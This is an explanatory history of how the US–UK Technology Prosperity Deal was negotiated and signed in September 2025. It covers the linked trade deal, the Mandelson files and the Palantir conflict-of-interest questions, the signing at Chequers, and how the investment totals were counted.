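# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal: how it was negotiated and signed in September 2025

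## The trade deal and the promise of a technology agreement, February to May 2025

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom. It records what they intend to do together on artificial intelligence (AI), civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies, but has no legal force. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The text published by the White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, lists the place of signature as Chequers, the prime minister's country house in Buckinghamshire. The signing took place on the last day of Trump's second state visit to the United Kingdom.

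Both the state visit and the technology talks go back to 27 February 2025, when Starmer called on Trump at the White House.

### The invitation

A state visit is a formal visit by a head of state, hosted by the King, with a guard of honour, a carriage procession and a banquet for about 150 guests. The House of Commons Library explains that the King invites foreign leaders on the advice of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office), so the choice of guest is political. Margaret Thatcher held in 1981 that such visits should promote the interests of the United Kingdom, and governments have used them that way.

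Starmer delivered King Charles III's invitation for a state visit in front of reporters, though such invitations normally go out in private. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2025), Starmer handed Trump a letter from the King, and after Trump read it, Starmer had to point out that he had not yet had an answer. "The answer is yes," Trump replied. Trump had already made a state visit in 2019, and no US president had ever made two. According to PBS News' *Trump meets with UK leader Starmer, receives invite from King Charles III*, the letter mentioned Balmoral and Dumfries House, both in Scotland. The King eventually received Trump at Windsor.

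Starmer had also come with a technology proposal. The UK Government's press release *Growth and security at heart of Prime Minister's meeting with President Trump*, issued the day before, suggested joint "moonshot" missions in fields including quantum and AI, a deeper partnership on space, and closer integration of the two countries' technology sectors. After the meeting Starmer announced, in *Prime Minister's remarks at the White House Press Conference*, that the two governments would begin work on a new economic deal "with advanced technology at its core". According to the official summary of the talks, the UK Government's *PM meeting with President Trump* (2025), the two leaders asked their teams to agree "a trade deal focused on tech". None of these three statements mentions nuclear power, which fills a large part of the memorandum the two leaders signed in September.

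In February, British officials described a single trade agreement that would mainly cover technology, but that plan did not last through the spring.

### The Economic Prosperity Deal

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most countries, including 10% on most British goods. Separate tariffs already applied to cars and steel. The British government's first priority was now tariff relief for its exporters. Trump and Starmer discussed trade by phone that month, and the White House's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with Prime Minister Starmer* (2025) adds that Trump was looking forward to the state visit.

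On 8 May the two leaders announced the Economic Prosperity Deal. Its short text, the White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025), fixed some tariffs and set an agenda for negotiating the rest. The UK Government's *Update on the UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal (EPD)* (2025) records further terms that followed in June. The first tariff cuts took effect at the end of that month, as the UK Government announced in *UK-US trade deal kicks into gear*. Lentini and Adam's *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (2026), written for the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, traces what became of each item over the following year.

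| Goods | Terms of May and June 2025 | Position by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | US tariff down from 27.5% to 10% for the first 100,000 British cars a year | In force since the end of June 2025 |
| Aircraft engines and parts | US drops its extra 10% tariff | In force since the end of June 2025 |
| Beef | Each country opens a quota of 13,000 tonnes to the other | UK quota open since June 2025, US quota since January 2026 |
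| Ethanol | UK admits 1.4 billion litres of US ethanol a year duty-free | UK quota in place |
| Steel and aluminium | US to set a quota at its ordinary tariff rates, if the UK meets conditions on supply chains and plant ownership | No quota |
| Medicines | The two countries to negotiate preferential US treatment | Terms agreed |
| Most other goods | US keeps its 10% tariff | Tariff ended in February 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling |

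The US was to charge 25% on cars above the quota, on top of the ordinary tariff, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The last row of the table makes the deal look slightly better than it was. The 10% tariff ended because the court held that the president had no power to impose it under the emergency law he had used, and the administration soon introduced a temporary 10% surcharge under a different law.

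The General Terms left much more to later talks than they settled. The two governments said they would negotiate provisions on digital trade, including financial services, and on paperless customs procedures. They also planned to discuss product standards, public procurement, export controls, intellectual property, labour practices and the environment. Both recognised that the arrangement was not legally binding, and either could end it by written notice.

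The trade document contains only one sentence on technology, in its introduction, where the governments wrote that, alongside the document, "we are continuing discussions toward a transformative technology partnership between our countries". They named no technologies, set no deadline, and did not say what form a partnership would take. Lentini and Adam (2025), in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, call the September memorandum delivery on a commitment made in May. That is a generous reading, since the governments had committed only to further talks. The sentence does show that technology had moved out of the trade deal and into separate negotiations. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* likewise describes talks on "a separate technology deal".

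The technology agreement was only partly separate from the trade deal. In September the two governments tied the memorandum's operation to progress on the trade deal, and in December 2025 the United States suspended work on the memorandum.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

Governments that want to write down a plan without being bound by international law, as they would be under a treaty, often sign a memorandum of understanding. Gautier's *What distinguishes a legally binding agreement from a non-legally binding instrument?* quotes the Foreign Office's definition, in which a memorandum records "commitments" but its form and wording express an intention that it should not be legally binding.

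A document's title does not by itself determine whether it is binding. Philippe Gautier, the registrar of the International Court of Justice, shows that judges look at a document's terms and the circumstances in which governments adopted it. In 1994 the court held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's minister could not say afterwards that he had meant only to record a political understanding. In 2017 it reached the same conclusion about a paper that Kenya and Somalia had called a memorandum of understanding.

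British drafters therefore choose their words carefully. In a set of slides, *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, lists safer equivalents for treaty language. Where a treaty has "parties" who "shall" do things and "enters into force", a non-binding document has "participants" who "will" or "intend to" do things and "comes into operation". Hill also recommends stating expressly that the document is not binding. The Technology Prosperity Deal follows this pattern closely and includes such a statement. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, confirmed to Parliament that the deal was a political and policy-level understanding with no legally binding obligations (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026).

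The form also determines how much say legislators get. The British government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that a vote against it in the Commons blocks ratification. If the government still wants to go ahead, it must lay a statement of its reasons, which starts another 21-day period. A memorandum does not have to go through this process. Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords in April 2026 that the government treats memoranda like other expressions of policy, and may need to bring them to Parliament's attention where they raise questions of public importance (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026). In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a memorandum needs no vote.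 A memorandum is therefore quick to conclude, but also easy to drop.

### Two disputes the trade deal left alone

American officials had objected for some time to two British laws affecting technology companies. Neither appears in the General Terms.

The older dispute is about the Digital Services Tax, which the United Kingdom introduced in April 2020. It is a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies to a corporate group only if its worldwide revenue from these activities exceeds £500 million a year and more than £25 million of that comes from British users. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt, so a group with £1 billion of such revenue would ordinarily owe 2% of £975 million, or £19.5 million.

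British governments defended the tax as a temporary measure that would end once countries agreed on a better way to share taxing rights. They argued that existing rules let a platform earn a great deal from British users while paying little British corporation tax. The United States complained that, with thresholds this high, the tax applied mostly to American companies. The US Trade Representative found the tax discriminatory in January 2021 and prepared retaliatory tariffs, which the United States withdrew later that year under a compromise. On 21 February 2025, six days before Starmer's visit, Trump ordered officials to consider renewing the investigation. American companies also had support in Britain, where Lentini and Adam wanted the government to use its 2025 review of the tax to reconsider its long-term role.

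The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services with users in the United Kingdom, wherever they are based, to reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. British ministers presented the act as child protection and law enforcement, but its American critics saw a foreign government regulating the speech of American companies and, through them, of American citizens. Vice President JD Vance made a similar complaint in the Oval Office on 27 February, without naming the act. Starmer answered that Britain had had free speech for a very long time and was proud of it.

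The May text left out both laws, so each government could announce a deal without conceding anything on them. But the promised negotiations on digital trade gave American officials an obvious opportunity to raise the laws again.

### The two AI institutes

On AI, at least, the technology talks could build on existing institutions. After the United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, both governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. The American institute was part of the Department of Commerce, and the British one was part of the technology department.

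On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI safety institutes. The institutes planned a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and exchanges of staff. By the end of 2024 they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. So when British officials pitched an AI partnership to Trump in February 2025, they were partly offering to continue one that the Biden administration had begun.

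By then the word "safety" was going out of favour. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and both the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, but many observers took the renaming as a signal to Washington, and the timing makes that reading plausible.

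The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reason more bluntly than Kyle had, saying that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed under the guise of national security. The centre would continue to test models for security risks. It would also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, a task related to the dispute over the Online Safety Act. The September memorandum provides for cooperation between the two bodies under their new names.

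### The people involved

Lutnick had an interest in both tracks because his Department of Commerce housed the American AI institute and he was one of Trump's main negotiators on tariffs. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was responsible for science policy. He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, knew the British technology industry from running the London office of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

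On the British side, Kyle was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from July 2024 and held the post for almost the whole negotiation. He left it before the signing, in a reshuffle on 5 September 2025, when Starmer made him business and trade secretary and replaced him with Liz Kendall, who had been work and pensions secretary.

Peter Mandelson, a former Labour cabinet minister and European trade commissioner, became ambassador to Washington in February 2025, shortly before Starmer's visit. He was in the Oval Office on 8 May when Trump announced the trade deal, with Starmer on the phone. Starmer dismissed him on 11 September, a week before the signing at Chequers, over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The House of Commons later ordered the government to publish its papers on his time as ambassador. These Mandelson files, released in March, June and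 November 2026, made public a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed largely private.

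## Negotiating the memorandum, May to September 2025

In May the two governments had promised little on technology beyond further talks. Most of what the public knows about the next four months comes from the Mandelson files, and the way the UK government compiled them limits what they can prove.

### The Mandelson files

On 4 February 2026 the House of Commons passed a humble address, a motion that formally asks the King to direct ministers to hand over papers. It covered Mandelson's appointment, his departure and his communications with ministers and officials in between. The government published the papers in three volumes. The first, the Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address of the Honourable the House* (2026), came out on 11 March and deals mainly with how he got and lost the job. The second came out in June, in several parts under the same title, and contains most of the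 correspondence on the Technology Partnership, as British officials then called the planned agreement. The third, which is 85 pages long, came out on 26 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Update on the Government response to the Humble Address motion* (2026).

For the second volume, the Cabinet Office told departments to look for messages between Mandelson and ministers, senior special advisers, permanent secretaries and directors general. It excluded diplomatic telegrams, briefing papers and most emails to wider distribution lists. It also asked Mandelson, through his solicitors, for material on his personal phone, and he declined. Because the search was built around Mandelson's correspondence, its results would make him look central whether or not he was. The search also missed much of the work of junior officials, who usually do the drafting.

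The released papers are heavily redacted. The government sent more than 300 documents to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which agreed what to remove on grounds of national security or international relations. The papers the UK Government released in June include a long, exasperated exchange about whether a manufacturer could finish a red ministerial dispatch box in time for officials to give it to Trump. The progress reports on the technology talks from the same fortnight are redacted except for their headings and a list of jobs.

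### Mandelson's pitch, May to July

Mandelson made the case for a technology agreement in public first. On 27 May he told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the transatlantic alliance needed a "boot up the backside". The Independent reported that he called China a more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been and argued that the two governments should unleash new technologies rather than stifle them with excessive regulation.

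In July he was more specific about what Britain could offer. Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025) quotes him telling a roundtable that Britain, unlike the European Union, could regulate technology companies in a "friendly way". He added that his government was very conscious of online harms and of protecting children. This was a careful pitch to an administration that disliked the Online Safety Act, because it promised a friendly attitude but not a change in the law.

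The next dated step is a letter that Mandelson sent Starmer on 21 July, released only in November 2026. It briefed the prime minister for his meeting with Trump, who was about to spend five days in Scotland. *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole, 2026) quotes Mandelson's view that it was "vital that we use the President's Scottish visit" to make progress. The goal was to secure "an ambitious UK-US Technology Partnership" for the state visit. Mandelson also suggested that Starmer mention the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending law, which Congress had passed with very small Republican majorities.

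The letter shows that ten weeks after the trade deal, the British had settled on the state visit as their deadline and still thought they needed the president's help to meet it. The advice on flattery, which Newsweek put in its headline, is routine for an ambassador to give before a leaders' meeting. Starmer met Trump in Scotland on 28 July. The letter is evidence of what the embassy wanted him to raise there, but not of whether he raised it.

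### The August task force

By mid-August the British embassy in Washington was running the UK side of the talks through what it called a Tech Partnership Task Force. An embassy official sent situation reports to a long list of colleagues, with the third to sixth going out on 15, 19, 22 and 27 August. All four described the work as led by the embassy, with input from the technology department, the Cabinet Office and British posts elsewhere in the United States.

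The government removed the contents of the reports but left the list of jobs at the end of each one. Besides people for oversight, industry engagement, logistics and communications, the task force had policy leads for AI, quantum and nuclear. Those are the main subjects of the memorandum that Trump and Starmer signed five weeks later (fusion presumably came under nuclear). Starmer's February proposal had mentioned space but not nuclear power. The UK Space Agency was on the copy list in August, along with health, life sciences and defence officials, but none of those fields had a policy lead. So the two governments' agenda, or at least the British version of it, was settled by 15 August.

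Mandelson wrote to Starmer again on 21 August. According to Byline Times' *‘My Personal Pride and Joy’*, he headed the letter "The State Visit: Technology Partnership", and the government redacted the entire text. The redacted text could just as well be an ordinary account of what the Americans were asking for, which a government would also want to keep private, though critics have treated the redaction as suspicious. Six days later Mandelson forwarded the sixth situation report to Sir Oliver Robbins, the top official at the Foreign Office, adding only "Fyi".

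### The Ditchley lecture and the reshuffle

On 6 September Mandelson gave the annual lecture of the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences on transatlantic relations. It was his last big speech as ambassador and a chance to prepare British opinion for the state visit. In a draft dated 2 September he described a world of two superpowers, the United States and China, whose rivalry Britain could not avoid. He wrote that values, security and economics drew Britain towards the Americans, but that it could not ignore the Chinese market. In the lecture he called Trump a "risk-taker" who had delivered a "deafening wake-up call".

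Mandelson had taken advice on the text of the lecture from an employee of Global Counsel, the lobbying firm he co-founded in 2010. In notes dated 28 August, which Cole quotes, the employee warned him against an "apologia of the Trump administration". The employee thought people who followed public policy were so sceptical of Trump that Mandelson would persuade nobody if he seemed to have "drunk the Kool Aid". The employee also pointed out that pure hostility towards China did not fit the government's attempts to improve relations with Beijing. Mandelson replied that he would look at changes and soften the language on China. A few days later he told Peter Wilson, the British ambassador in Beijing, about some "modest tweaks" to the lecture.

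The advice was sensible, and nothing in the quoted passages would have helped a client of the firm. But it shows that the ambassador was still using his old company's staff on official business five weeks after he advised Starmer to praise Trump and three weeks before the signing.

Starmer made Kyle business and trade secretary in a reshuffle the day before the lecture, less than a fortnight before the deadline. Kyle remained in charge of the technology talks, which the move could have seriously damaged. Mandelson emailed him on 7 September, and on 8 September Kyle was in Washington. MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025), a summary of the British government's announcement, reports that he was to meet Kratsios and Krishnan there about the "AI pillar of the Tech Partnership". Kyle said he had come "to close the deal".

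The reshuffle therefore changed Kyle's title but had little effect on the negotiation. It did mean that, for the last ten days, he was finishing the technology agreement while also responsible for the unfinished tariff talks under the Economic Prosperity Deal. Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, took over a document that others had negotiated.

### Mandelson's dismissal and the last week

On 10 September the Sun published emails in which Mandelson told Jeffrey Epstein to "fight for early release" shortly before Epstein went to prison in 2008. Starmer said that day that he had confidence in his ambassador, but withdrew him the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, pointed to Mandelson's suggestion that Epstein's first conviction was wrongful and should be challenged. In the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Ambassador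 to the US* (2025), the government said Mandelson's relationship with Epstein was "materially different" from what it had known when it appointed him.

Mandelson sent a farewell email the same day, apparently to the embassy's staff. Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026) quotes him as saying they were leaving relations with the United States in really good condition. He looked forward to a magnificent state visit and to the new Technology Partnership, which he called "my personal pride and joy".

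On 12 September the Financial Times' *US and UK near tech, nuclear and whisky deals* (2025) described the two governments as rushing to finalise agreements on nuclear reactors, AI data centres and whisky. On 13 September the British embassy announced that the leaders would sign a technology agreement within days, though negotiators had yet to settle the final details. According to Renshaw's *UK, US to sign multibillion-dollar tech deal during Trump’s visit*, the embassy listed semiconductors, telecommunications, AI and quantum computing among its subjects. The governments' usual short description of the memorandum leaves out semiconductors and telecommunications, which suggests that they were still adjusting the emphasis, or at least the publicity, five days before the signing.

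The name also changed in this last week. The British had used "Technology Partnership" or "Tech Partnership" in July, in August, on 8 September and in Mandelson's farewell email of 11 September. *The U.S.-UK Special Relationship* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued for the state visit, calls the agreement the "TPD", for Technology Prosperity Deal. Newsweek used the later name when it wrote in 2026 that Mandelson had urged Starmer to lobby for a "Technology Prosperity Deal" in July.

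Nobody has publicly explained the change of name. The new name matches that of the Economic Prosperity Deal, and "deal" is a word Trump likes, so it is reasonable to guess that the Americans suggested it. But the British also had a reason to present the two documents as a pair, since both were supposed to show that Starmer's approach to Trump was working.

### Who shaped the deal

Mandelson's claim to credit for the agreement has some basis. He argued for it publicly from May, pressed the prime minister on it in July, and headed the embassy that led the British work in August. But junior officials at the embassy wrote the surviving situation reports, in which he appears only as a recipient. The negotiators also finished without him after his removal a week before the deadline, with less trouble than would be expected if the agreement had depended on his personal dealings with the White House.

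Kyle's claim is narrower and easier to accept. He was the responsible minister from the start until 5 September, and he met two of the White House's senior technology officials when the text needed decisions. The phrase "to close the deal" exaggerates slightly, because the embassy still described the details as unsettled on 13 September.

The main gap in the evidence is on the American side. Kyle went to Kratsios and Krishnan to discuss AI, so Kratsios was evidently one of the people who could agree terms, but this doesn't show that he drafted anything. The Mandelson files contain little on this because the government searched for correspondence between British officials. The third volume does include an exchange between Mandelson and unnamed American officials, but it dates from April 2025 and, according to Cole, concerns alternatives to the World Trade Organization.

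The British appear to have been the first to want the agreement, and to have chosen the deadline and organised the work. The embassy seems to have done more of that work than the technology department. It is not known how far the Americans rewrote the British proposals. Claims that Mandelson deserves credit or blame for the deal rely on a record that the House of Commons ordered because of him.

### Global Counsel and Palantir

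The complaint about conflicts of interest starts with Mandelson's shareholding in Global Counsel, which he kept throughout his time in Washington. The firm's clients included Palantir, an American data-analysis company with large military and health contracts, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Both companies stood to gain from closer technology ties between the two countries.

Officials had identified the problem before Starmer appointed Mandelson. In a due diligence check completed in December 2024, which the Cabinet Office published in the first volume, they noted that he had resigned as a director of Global Counsel that May but remained its president, with "significant control". They wrote that his role and interest in the firm "would have to cease" if he became ambassador. On 20 December, Starmer's private secretary for foreign affairs sent Mandelson the Foreign Office's rules on conflicts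 of interest, which require staff to declare even a perceived conflict, meaning one that could make a reasonable person doubt their judgement.

He nevertheless kept the shares until February 2026, the month Global Counsel went into administration. Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes Palantir's government contracts, cites reports that his stake was about 21%. An investor had bought into the firm in April 2024 at a valuation of £30 million, so a 21% stake would have been worth roughly £6.3 million at the time.

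Critics point to a series of contacts with Palantir. Starmer visited the company's Washington showroom on 27 February 2025, the same day as his first visit to the White House under Trump. Mandelson's office arranged the showroom visit, and Mandelson went with him. Starmer met Alex Karp, the chief executive, and Louis Mosley, the company's UK head. On 22 July, the day after his letter about the Scottish trip, Mandelson wrote to two of Starmer's closest aides to ask whether the prime minister would like to meet Palantir's co-founder, Peter Thiel, whom he called "this celebrated techie".

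On 25 August Ministry of Defence officials circulated a draft joint statement for the state visit. Downing Street sent back some questions, and on 26 August an official passed them on by email and asked who at the ministry was leading on "the potential Palantir announcement". James Roscoe, Mandelson's deputy, also wanted to know. Mark Newton, the embassy's senior defence official, answered on 27 August that the national armaments director was handling the matter and that the defence secretary's office had asked for urgent advice. Roscoe forwarded this to Mandelson at 9:03 that morning, in case he was in touch with John Healey, the defence secretary. Mandelson replied two minutes later: "I am reluctant to intervene on Palantir." Roscoe said he understood and would keep pressing Newton.

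Byline Times describes this exchange as part of Mandelson's effort to secure a Palantir announcement in time for the visit, and says he "weighed in" with his reply. The emails support a milder account, in which Downing Street raised the announcement, the embassy followed it up, and Mandelson turned down a request to help. He gave no reason. He may have been thinking of his shares, which would be to his credit, or he may have seen no advantage in bothering Healey. His caution in August is hard to reconcile with his offer in July to introduce Thiel.

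Palantir made its announcement on 17 September, six days after Mandelson's dismissal. Byline Times reported that the company would invest £1.5 billion in the United Kingdom and expand its work for the Ministry of Defence to £750 million over five years, replacing a three-year arrangement worth £75 million. The Financial Times (2026) puts the government contract that Palantir later won at £240 million. The £750 million therefore looks like an estimate of what the partnership might lead to, and the £240 million like money the ministry had committed.

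Byline Times also says that the arrangement was "folded into" the Technology Prosperity Deal, and its headline attaches Mandelson's "pride and joy" to Palantir. Neither claim is well supported. In his farewell email, Mandelson used that phrase for the Technology Partnership and did not mention Palantir. The emails about Palantir concerned a defence statement, which British defence staff were negotiating with the Pentagon, while the embassy's task force dealt with AI, quantum and nuclear. The White House also listed its new defence agreements with Britain under a separate heading from the TPD, and the memorandum itself awards no contracts. The state visit linked the Palantir announcement to the memorandum by giving officials working on both the same deadline.

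Foxglove's main objection is that Mandelson played a key role in a technology agreement while he owned part of a firm that lobbied for technology companies, which would be a conflict of interest even if no client received anything improper. On this point OpenAI may matter more than Palantir, because AI was the first item on the task force's list and OpenAI was one of the companies preparing an announcement for the visit. The files can't settle the matter, because the Cabinet Office redacted some company names other than Palantir and Global Counsel where it judged them irrelevant to the Commons motion. Foxglove concedes that it does not know whether Palantir's access and its later defence contract were connected.

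The government has defended its handling of the papers more readily than its handling of the shares. It says no minister or special adviser decided on any redaction, and that officials redacted references to Palantir only where the Intelligence and Security Committee agreed. In February 2026 Downing Street refused to say whether Starmer knew when he visited Palantir's showroom that the company was a client of his ambassador's firm. MPs were still pursuing the matter that summer, when one asked in a written question (UK Parliament, 2026) whether the Ministry of Defence had corresponded with Global Counsel while Mandelson was in Washington.

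## The state visit, the signing and the investment pledges, 16 to 18 September 2025

Negotiators were still settling details on 13 September. On 16 September, the day Trump flew to Britain, the British government announced that the two countries had agreed the Technology Prosperity Deal. Its press release, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, also credited the deal with £31 billion of investment in British AI and technology.

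The government wrote that the deal was "already bearing fruit" two days before the leaders signed it. Companies need longer than that to plan a data centre, so the memorandum cannot have directly caused the investments. The state visit probably gave companies a convenient date to announce plans they already had.

Microsoft made the largest technology pledge, $30 billion over four years, and Google promised £5 billion over two. Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most advanced AI, said it and its partners would install 120,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) in the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK, a British branch of OpenAI's data-centre programme. They expected to put some of it in the North East of England, where the government was creating an "AI Growth Zone" to speed up construction.

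On 17 September the government raised the total to £150 billion. Most of the increase came from the American investment firm Blackstone, though the new list also included Palantir's defence investment and pledges from banks, property companies and a refinery.

### The Windsor banquet

That evening the King gave a banquet for 160 guests at Windsor Castle. The guests included Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone, according to the BBC's *Royals, Maga and tech CEOs*. The Irish Times' *Behind ancient castle walls, the rich and powerful celebrate Trump* (2025), first published by the New York Times, also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Marc Benioff of Salesforce.

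The hosts seated Starmer beside Schwarzman, whose firm accounted for 60% of the £150 billion, and Hassabis beside David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Altman sat next to Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, and Cook sat next to Trump's daughter Tiffany.

The seating plan isn't evidence that the guests took part in the negotiation. The government had announced the agreement the day before, and Badenoch and Tiffany Trump had no power to change it. Some of the companies may have influenced the text earlier in the summer, but the plan isn't evidence of that either.

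### The signing at Chequers

The best record of the next day is *Pool Reports of September 18, 2025* (Haberman, 2025), written as events happened for reporters who were not there. Trump landed at Chequers at 10:47 a.m. He and Starmer toured a display of Winston Churchill's belongings and talked alone for what Starmer later called the best part of an hour.

The two leaders entered a white tent at 1:13 p.m., where business leaders stood to applaud them. They sat at a table in front of a sign reading "tech prosperity deal". Each gave a speech, and officials then brought over the document. Reporters left at 1:33, so the speeches and signing took about twenty minutes.

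Before signing, Trump jokingly asked his officials whether he should. Holland, MacAskill and Smout's *‘Taking over the world’* (2025) and Haberman's report both say that he asked Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and joked that he would blame Bessent if the deal was no good. MPR News' *Trump and Starmer sign a tech deal before holding private talks* quotes him as asking "Should I sign this Howard? Scott?", addressing Howard Lutnick as well as Bessent. Both men were in the tent. There is no reason to read the joke as doubt about the text.

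Starmer greeted several executives by first name in his speech (*PM's remarks at the State Visit business event*, 2025). *Remarks at a Reception for Business Leaders With Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2025), the official American record from the Office of the Federal Register, identifies them as Huang, Hassabis, Nadella, Schwarzman, Ruth Porat of Google, Jane Fraser of Citigroup and Larry Fink of BlackRock.

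Huang, Nadella, Hassabis, Schwarzman and Porat therefore attended both the banquet and the signing. Fox Business' *Rupert Murdoch joins US business leaders at Trump's UK state dinner* (2025) places Porat at Windsor. The records show Altman and Cook only at the banquet. They may also have attended the signing, since Haberman's reports that day do not include the full guest list she requested from the White House.

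### How each side described the deal

Trump said the agreement would help the two countries "dominate the future of artificial intelligence" and that the United States was well ahead of China, according to AJ Bell's *Trump and Starmer sign tech deal to mark 'new era' for relationship*. He was less sure of himself when he left his script. He told the executives that AI was "taking over the world", said to Huang, "I don't know what you're doing here", and added that he and Starmer both hoped the executives were right.

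At the press conference that afternoon, Trump promised Britain a secure supply of the best AI hardware and software, and pointed out that "we supply that". In the transcript, the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2025), Starmer described a more equal relationship. He said the two countries had "renewed the special relationship for a new era" and were now "first partners in science and technology". He talked about curing diseases, strengthening democracy, creating jobs and lowering household bills. At the signing in the tent, he had called the memorandum both the "Tech Prosperity Deal" and the "Technology Partnership", the older British name.

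Trump's remark about supply comes closer to describing the investment pledges, most of which involved American companies building or equipping data centres in Britain. The BBC reported that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had since worked for Meta, had warned that the country could become a "vassal state" dependent on a handful of American companies.

In the evening Kyle spoke at a reception at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, to an audience that included Lutnick, Kratsios, Kendall and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves. In his speech, *Business Secretary sets out ambition to build on momentum of State Visit* (2025), he thanked Lutnick for his "decisive role" in the Economic Prosperity Deal. Huang held a separate reception at King's Cross that day, and NVIDIA lists Starmer, Kendall, Kyle and Lutnick among the guests.

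After the signing, Kratsios discussed the deal on a panel with Kendall and Kyle at Imperial College London. Johns, in *Landmark tech deal celebrated as new era for UK-US science and innovation*, quotes him calling it the "first and the most comprehensive tech deal" of Trump's second presidency. He doubted that the administration would ever do one as big again. As the first deal of its kind, it had no earlier ones to be compared with, but Kratsios also gave a concrete reason for his claim. He said the United States had the computing infrastructure and Britain had large collections of biological data, which researchers from both countries could use together. Kendall talked about new drugs, AI in education and helping British start-ups to grow.

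### What the totals count

Officials gave six different totals in three days. The table compares them at about $1.36 to the pound, the rate the British government used.

| Total | Who gave it | What it covers | In the other currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| £31 billion | UK government, 16 September | Investment in British AI and technology | $42 billion |
| £150 billion | UK government, 17 September | All American investment in the UK, including nearly all of the £31 billion | $204 billion |
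| £280 billion | UK government, 17 September | Investment in both directions, plus British government purchases from American companies | $381 billion |
| £250 billion | Starmer, 18 September | Money "flowing both ways" | $340 billion |
| Around $300 billion | Kyle, 18 September | Additions to investment between the two countries | £220 billion |
| $350 billion | Trump and the White House, 18 September | "Commercial outcomes" in both countries, including British government purchases | £257 billion |

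Seven pledges in the press release account for the £31 billion total. Microsoft pledged £22 billion, Google £5 billion, CoreWeave £1.5 billion, Salesforce £1.4 billion, AI Pathfinder at least £1 billion, BlackRock £0.5 billion and Scale AI £0.04 billion, which adds up to £31.4 billion. The government attributed the £31 billion to American companies, but AI Pathfinder is British, and without it the sum is £30.4 billion.

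That list gives no amount for Nvidia. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts Nvidia's contribution at £11 billion. Adding this to the pledges from Microsoft and Google would give £38 billion, more than the government claimed for all the companies combined. The excess is probably due to double counting, because other companies would be spending part of their money on Nvidia's chips.

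The notes to the UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* explain how the total went from £150 billion to £280 billion. The government added about £60 billion that it planned to spend with American companies over five years. That leaves about £70 billion for British companies' investment in the United States. The biggest of these investments were $30 billion over five years from the drug company GSK and more than $5 billion a year from BP.

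Kyle's figure of $300 billion is consistent with this breakdown. Excluding government purchases, the £150 billion in one direction and the £70 billion in the other add up to £220 billion, or $299 billion.

Starmer's £250 billion and Trump's $350 billion are probably the same total, rounded differently in each currency. Neither government published a breakdown that adds up to it. The White House fact sheet lists the British government's purchases under the $350 billion, so if the two totals are the same, Starmer's "biggest investment package of its kind in British history" included ordinary public procurement. The White House also described the purchases as more than $80 billion from technology and defence companies, but according to the British notes, those companies would get only about $68 billion of that.

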